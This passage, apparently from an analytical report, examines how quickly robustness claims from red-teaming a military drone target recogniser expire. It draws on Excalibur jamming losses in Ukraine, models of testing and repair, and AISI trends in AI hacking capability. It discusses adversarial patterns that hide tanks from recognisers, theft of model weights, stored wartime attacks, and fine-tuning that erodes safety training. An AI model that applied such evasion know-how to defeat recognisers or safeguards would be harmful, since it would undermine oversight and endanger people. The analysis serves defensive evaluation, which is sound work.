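Even an exact exchange rate between the testers' hours and an enemy's would be valid only for the weeks of the campaign. The eight testers attacked one build for ten weeks, and the enemy may attack the drone two years later, when it is running different software and he has better methods. A conditional claim therefore states a period. Its expiry is the point at which the evidence stops supporting it, which can happen for three reasons:

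- The system changes. The developer retrains the recogniser or fits a new camera, and the campaign tested neither.
- Attackers learn. Researchers publish a method, an enemy captures a drone, or his crews notice which covers work.
- Attack tools get cheaper. The recogniser and the known methods stay the same, but a search that took a team ten weeks now takes one person a few days.

The programme knows when it changes its own system, but it may never find out that an enemy has learned something. The best public record of enemies learning concerns a weapon without AI.

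### Excalibur at Yuma

Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers to a set of coordinates using GPS and an inertial unit, which tracks the shell's motion. The US Army tested one version, Increment 1b, at Yuma Proving Ground in early 2014. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the shell's estimated reliability was 97%, against a requirement of 90%, and its median miss distance was 2.0 metres, against a requirement of 10.

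The test included jamming, in which an enemy drowns out the satellite signals with stronger radio noise. DOT&E found that the shell met its accuracy requirement with and without jamming. But the published summary doesn't give the jammer's type, power or distance, or the number of shells the Army fired under jamming, so an outsider can't tell which enemy the result covered. The summary's description of the shell gives the 10-metre accuracy only for "an unjammed environment".

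Reliability, normally the share of shells that function as designed, also differs from hit rate, the share that strike their targets. A shell can function perfectly and still miss because its receiver has no signal. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, explains this for the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that adds GPS guidance to an ordinary bomb. The bomb lands within about 5 metres of its target with GPS, but its inertial unit alone can bring it only within 30 metres, which may be no use against a bridge.

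Russia's R-330Zh jammer transmits at 10 kilowatts and has a range of up to 30 kilometres. By RUSI's figures, its signal at that distance is more than ten million times as strong as the satellite's. The article gives the jammer's output as −70 dBm, which should be +70. Encryption lets a receiver reject false signals, but a strong enough jammer can still keep the receiver from picking up the true one.

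### Six weeks or seven months

In *Too Critical to Fail*, a statement to a US House subcommittee, Patt (2024) said that Excalibur shells had a 70% "efficiency rate hitting targets" when Ukraine first used them. After six weeks, the rate had fallen to 6% as Russia adapted its jamming. Patt, a former DARPA official, doesn't define efficiency and credits the figures to Jack Watling of RUSI in a footnote.

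Confidential Ukrainian assessments describe a slower fall. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that the shells' hit rate was more than 50% in early 2023 and fell below 10% over the next several months. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* relays a New York Times story based on one of the Ukrainian reports. It says that researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 shells fired around Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits fell from a high of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August.

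Both accounts end with a hit rate of 6%. Patt's 70% may date from 2022, before the study of 3,000 shells began. A collapse within six weeks is harder to reconcile with a low in August, because *Electronic warfare* (2023), a magazine article, dates the first failures to March and reports that weeks then passed without a hit. Russian jammers may have reached the three areas of the front in different months. If the hit rate in each area collapsed within six weeks of their arrival, the average over all three would have fallen slowly. Both accounts could then be right, but confirming this would require figures for each area.

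The low figures are also uncertain. According to the Ukrainian assessment, gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months, and observers did not see many of them land. Kyiv Post reports that only one shell in 19 hit at the worst point, and it is unclear whether anything besides jamming contributed. If only 19 shells were counted, the true hit rate could have been as high as 26%. The accounts don't say which version of the shell Ukraine fired, so the 2014 test may have used a different one. Even so, the accounts agree that the hit rate fell to less than a fifth of its starting value within months.

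### Different weapons, different rates

Other weapons in Ukraine declined at very different rates. The table's figures for GMLRS, a guided rocket, come from Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*, which reports RUSI research based on Ukrainian military data.

| Weapon | Hit rate over time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | 70% to 6% in six weeks | Patt |
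| Excalibur shell | 55% to 6% between January and August 2023 | Online.UA |
| JDAM bomb | Fell within weeks of its introduction in February 2023; improved kits arrived in May; lowest in July; over 60% for much of the year | The Washington Post |
| GMLRS rocket | Nearly 70% in 2022, about 30% in 2023–2024, often about 8% in 2025 | Militarnyi |
| GBU-39 small bomb | Nearly 90% after deliveries began in November 2023 | The Washington Post |

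GMLRS became less effective partly because Russian air defences learned to shoot the rockets down, so an official who had tested only for jamming would have missed one cause. The GBU-39 figure comes from assessments written by April 2024, at most five months after the first delivery. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that they expected the weapons that still worked to become less effective within a year.

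A repair can restore a weapon's hit rate for a while, as it did for the JDAM. Defense One (2023) similarly reported that Ukrainian and US forces modified the launchers for American rockets to get around Russian jamming, but Russia then modified the jamming and the US had to look for another answer. Patt estimates that a new weapon performs at its peak for about two weeks, and that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before its users have to reprogram or replace it.

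Officials and reporters chose to talk about these cases, and weapons that kept working make less news. Russian operators could also switch on a jammer and see shells miss the same day, while an enemy trying to hide a tank from a drone gets slower feedback because he may not know whether the drone noticed it. The figures therefore don't provide a decay rate for a recogniser, but they do contradict the idea that a claim made at acceptance will last for a weapon's service life. The loss may also extend beyond one war, since a Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Russia "definitely" shares what it learns with China, though he offered no proof.

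### Updates that end the claim

When an enemy adapts, the obvious response is to update the weapon. Patt told Congress that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieve about 50% efficiency, while units that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20%. But every update produces a build that the red team has not attacked. If each new build needed a ten-week campaign, and enemies adapted to it as quickly as they adapt to radios, testing would take up ten of the build's 13 useful weeks.

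Updates can also reopen old weaknesses. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, by Majumdar and Chavan (2026), cites research in which further training of a language model disrupted its earlier safety training. They propose that developers keep a growing collection of attacks that once worked, together with harmless cases, and require every new version to block all the attacks and none of the harmless cases. Without the harmless cases, a filter that blocked everything would pass.

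For a recogniser, the collection would hold photographs and physical copies of every pattern known to have hidden a tank, along with buses and barns that the recogniser must not report as tanks. A team could run the tests in days. If the updated recogniser passed, the official could still claim that it resists known patterns, but the pass would not support the claim that eight experts searched for 3,200 hours and found nothing new. How far that second claim still applies depends on how much the update changed, and there is no accepted way to measure this for a neural network. Fixing a display fault probably doesn't affect the claim, but retraining on a new set of images may.

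### What repeated testing and repair can cover

Even if one campaign's result expires, years of testing and repair might eventually leave nothing to find. Majumdar and Chavan work out when they would. In their model, testing proceeds in rounds, and an attack is covered if the current defence stops it and uncovered otherwise. They assume that in every round the testers have at least some fixed chance ε of finding each uncovered attack, that before the next round the developer repairs whatever they find, and that later updates preserve the repair.

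A particular attack then remains uncovered after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. If there are N possible attacks, the probability that any of them remains is at most

N(1 − ε)ᵗ

This shrinks towards zero, so testing and repair will eventually cover a fixed, finite set of attacks. By this bound, being 95% sure of covering 1,000 attacks takes 194 rounds when ε is 5%, or nearly four years at one round a week. When ε is 0.5%, it takes 1,976 rounds, or 38 years. The number of attacks matters much less than how hard the hardest one is to find. With only 40 attacks and ε at 5%, the programme would still need 131 rounds.

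Repairs that stop whole families of attacks greatly reduce the number of rounds needed. Suppose the 1,000 attacks fall into 20 families of 50, and testers try one attack at random in each round. Repairing all 1,000 takes 7,485 rounds on average if each repair stops one attack, but 72 if each repair stops a whole family.

The result changes if the set of attacks keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan consider language models that accept ever longer inputs, which make room for attacks that didn't fit before. In their example, the attacks form an endless list, and the defence in round t covers the first t of them. Testing and repair therefore cover every attack eventually, but in every round the next one still works. Some attack always remains uncovered when the list is endless and each defence covers only finitely many attacks, but a list that stopped growing could still be covered completely.

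The list of possible attacks on a recogniser grows when the developer adds a sensor. An infrared camera, for example, gives the enemy a reason to try heated panels. A printer can produce only a finite number of patterns, but there are so many that testers have practically no chance of finding a particular one in a given round. The guarantee for finite sets is then true but useless to an official. It also assumes that repairs always work and always last, which Majumdar and Chavan say a programme has to verify.

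### When attacks get cheaper

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how fast AI systems are improving at attacking software. CyberScoop explains that it measures the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete on its own with 80% reliability. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it estimated every 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, but AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

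If the effort needed to attack the recogniser halved every four months, it would halve three times in a year, and an enemy could then repeat the red team's 3,200 hours of work in 400. The table shows how many hours that work would take at this rate and at AISI's two rates.

| Effort halves every | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1,903 | 1,131 | 400 |
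| 4.7 months | 1,321 | 545 | 93 |
| 4 months | 1,131 | 400 | 50 |

The official can turn this into an expiry date. Take an enemy who spends 320 hours. On the day the campaign ends, the Bayesian formula with a flat prior gives him a 9% chance of finding a break. A year later, at the four-month rate, each of his hours is worth eight, and his chance is 44%. If the official tolerates a chance p from an enemy with A hours, and effort halves every d months, the claim from H clean hours expires after

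t = d × log₂( pH / ((1 − p)A) )

With p at 20%, the claim holds for 5.3 months at the four-month rate and 10.6 months at the eight-month rate. Doubling the length of the campaign adds only one halving period, so at the four-month rate another 3,200 hours of testing would extend the claim by four months. A two-year extension would take 64 times the original hours.

These figures assume that each doubling in the length of task a model can complete halves the effort an enemy needs, which is a strong assumption. A model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily finish the old ones in half the time. AISI's tasks also involve software, while an enemy tests paint and netting on a vehicle. If half of his hours go into painting and driving, which AI does not speed up, an eightfold improvement in the other half reduces 3,200 hours to 1,800, and no improvement can bring the total below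 1,600. The 400-hour figure is a fair warning if the enemy computes patterns from the model's weights, but it is too low if he works by trial and error with a captured drone.

Cheaper hacking could, however, let an enemy who has only the drone steal the recogniser's weights. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in six out of ten attempts, starting from inside the network. The contractor that trains the recogniser keeps the weights on its own network. If an enemy stole them, the claim based on testers who lacked the weights would no longer apply to him, however slowly his other costs were falling.

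Majumdar and Chavan also model the effect of falling costs on the defence. An attacker and a defender race to find the same weakness. If the attacker gets there first, he profits until the defender repairs it. In this model, a rational attacker gives up when

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ v × r / c

where v is the value to him of each unit of time that the attack works, r is how much he finds per unit of effort, and c is the cost of that effort. If c halves, the defender has to double the product on the left. If it halves every four months, the product has to rise eightfold in a year. In one of their numerical examples, where attacks are very cheap, the best defence spends nothing extra on finding weaknesses and puts all its extra money into repairing them faster. The numbers in the example are illustrative, and the model fits a thief better than an army, because a thief earns more the longer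 the hole stays open. An enemy who needs to hide his tanks for one morning gets most of the value before any repair could arrive.

### Dates, triggers and a month's warning

European Common Criteria certificates carry a fixed expiry date. A date works even if nobody notices a change in the threat, but someone has to choose it beforehand, and a term that suits a bank card may be far too long for a weapon. If the term were five years and effort halved every four months, the 3,200 hours would shrink to about six minutes before the certificate expired. No one should trust the trend over that long a period, but the expiry formula gives between five and 11 months for the invented campaign, which is a more defensible starting point. Renewal is useful only if the evaluators search afresh with current tools. The flaw in Infineon's chips went undetected through about 80 evaluations.

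An event trigger ends or suspends the claim when something specific happens. For the recogniser, a sensible list might include:

- any retraining, or a change of camera or processor
- evidence that an enemy has read the weights
- a published attack on the model from which the developer started, or on a close relative
- a fall in performance in combat.

The list omits the loss of a drone over enemy territory because the eight testers already had the unit. It would have to include such a loss if they had worked only from recordings.

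A performance trigger would have worked well for Excalibur. Suppose gunners counted hits in batches of 20 observed shells and raised the alarm at five or fewer. A batch would raise a false alarm 0.6% of the time at a hit rate of 55%, and a true alarm 99.9% of the time at a hit rate of 6%. At the average rate of fire in the Ukrainian study, a batch would take about two days to fill if observers saw every shell land.

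It would work much less well for a recogniser. A shell that misses leaves a crater in the wrong place, but a drone that fails to recognise a painted tank records nothing. To learn the drone's miss rate, the unit would have to compare its log with what other sensors detected in the same place. Without that comparison, a new paint pattern could spread through an enemy army and the log would show only an apparent drop in the number of tanks.

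In their safety case for an AI assistant, Clymer and colleagues want the developer to act before the risk crosses the threshold. The red team keeps working after release, searches the internet for new attacks and buys them on black markets. The developer uses the results to forecast the risk one month ahead. If the forecast exceeds the threshold, the developer has that month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

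They call the month arbitrary, a stand-in for however long the developer needs to react. To check that it is short enough, they simulate the worst case, in which someone finds an attack that defeats the safeguards completely. In their example, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold, because the novices in it need a long time to carry out a harmful project. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if an attacker could do large-scale harm in a few days.

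Weapons are usually in that position. If Excalibur's hit rate fell by a constant proportion each week, from 70% to 6% in six weeks, it would have been about 12% after a month. If it fell from 55% to 6% between January and August, by a constant proportion each month, it would have been about 40% after the first month. A month's reaction time would be tolerable with the slower decline but nearly useless with the faster one, so an official would need to know which account is right before copying the rule.

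The worst-case question is still worth asking of a weapon. If the recogniser stopped working against painted tanks today, how many missions would the drones fly before someone noticed and gave the order to stop? At 50 missions a day and ten days to react, they would fly 500. The order is also harder to give than for a chatbot, which a company can restrict from one office. An army would have to ground drones that its troops rely on, or at least make an operator confirm every target. A repair takes longer if it needs new hardware. Ukraine's improved JDAM kits arrived about three months after the bombs were introduced.

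### A counter held back for war

Triggers and forecasts depend on attacks becoming visible. Russia used its jammers every day because it was at war, so Ukraine could watch the hit rate fall. In peacetime, an enemy who has found a pattern that hides tanks has a good reason not to use it, because each use might give the developer an example to use in fixing the weakness. A pattern saved for the first day of an offensive would work against every drone at once, and the hit rate would be low from the start instead of declining over weeks or months.

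Years of peacetime service without an incident are very weak evidence that a claim still holds, just as years of ordinary play were for KataGo's robustness. Retesting on fixed dates has the advantage that a red team returns even when nothing has happened. The new team may find an attack the enemy has found, but only if it has similar skills and access.

An enemy who holds back his pattern also risks losing it, because any retraining might close the weakness, even if the developer never knew it was there. He found the pattern on one build, perhaps on a drone that crashed years earlier, and he can't test it against the current software without capturing another drone or stealing the update. Frequent updates thus shorten the life of an enemy's stored attacks as well as that of the official's claim. How much they help depends on whether the weakness is specific to one set of weights or common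 to the whole approach. The Go program remained beatable even after a switch to a different type of network, so an enemy whose pattern exploits a weakness shared by all such recognisers may only have to adjust it.
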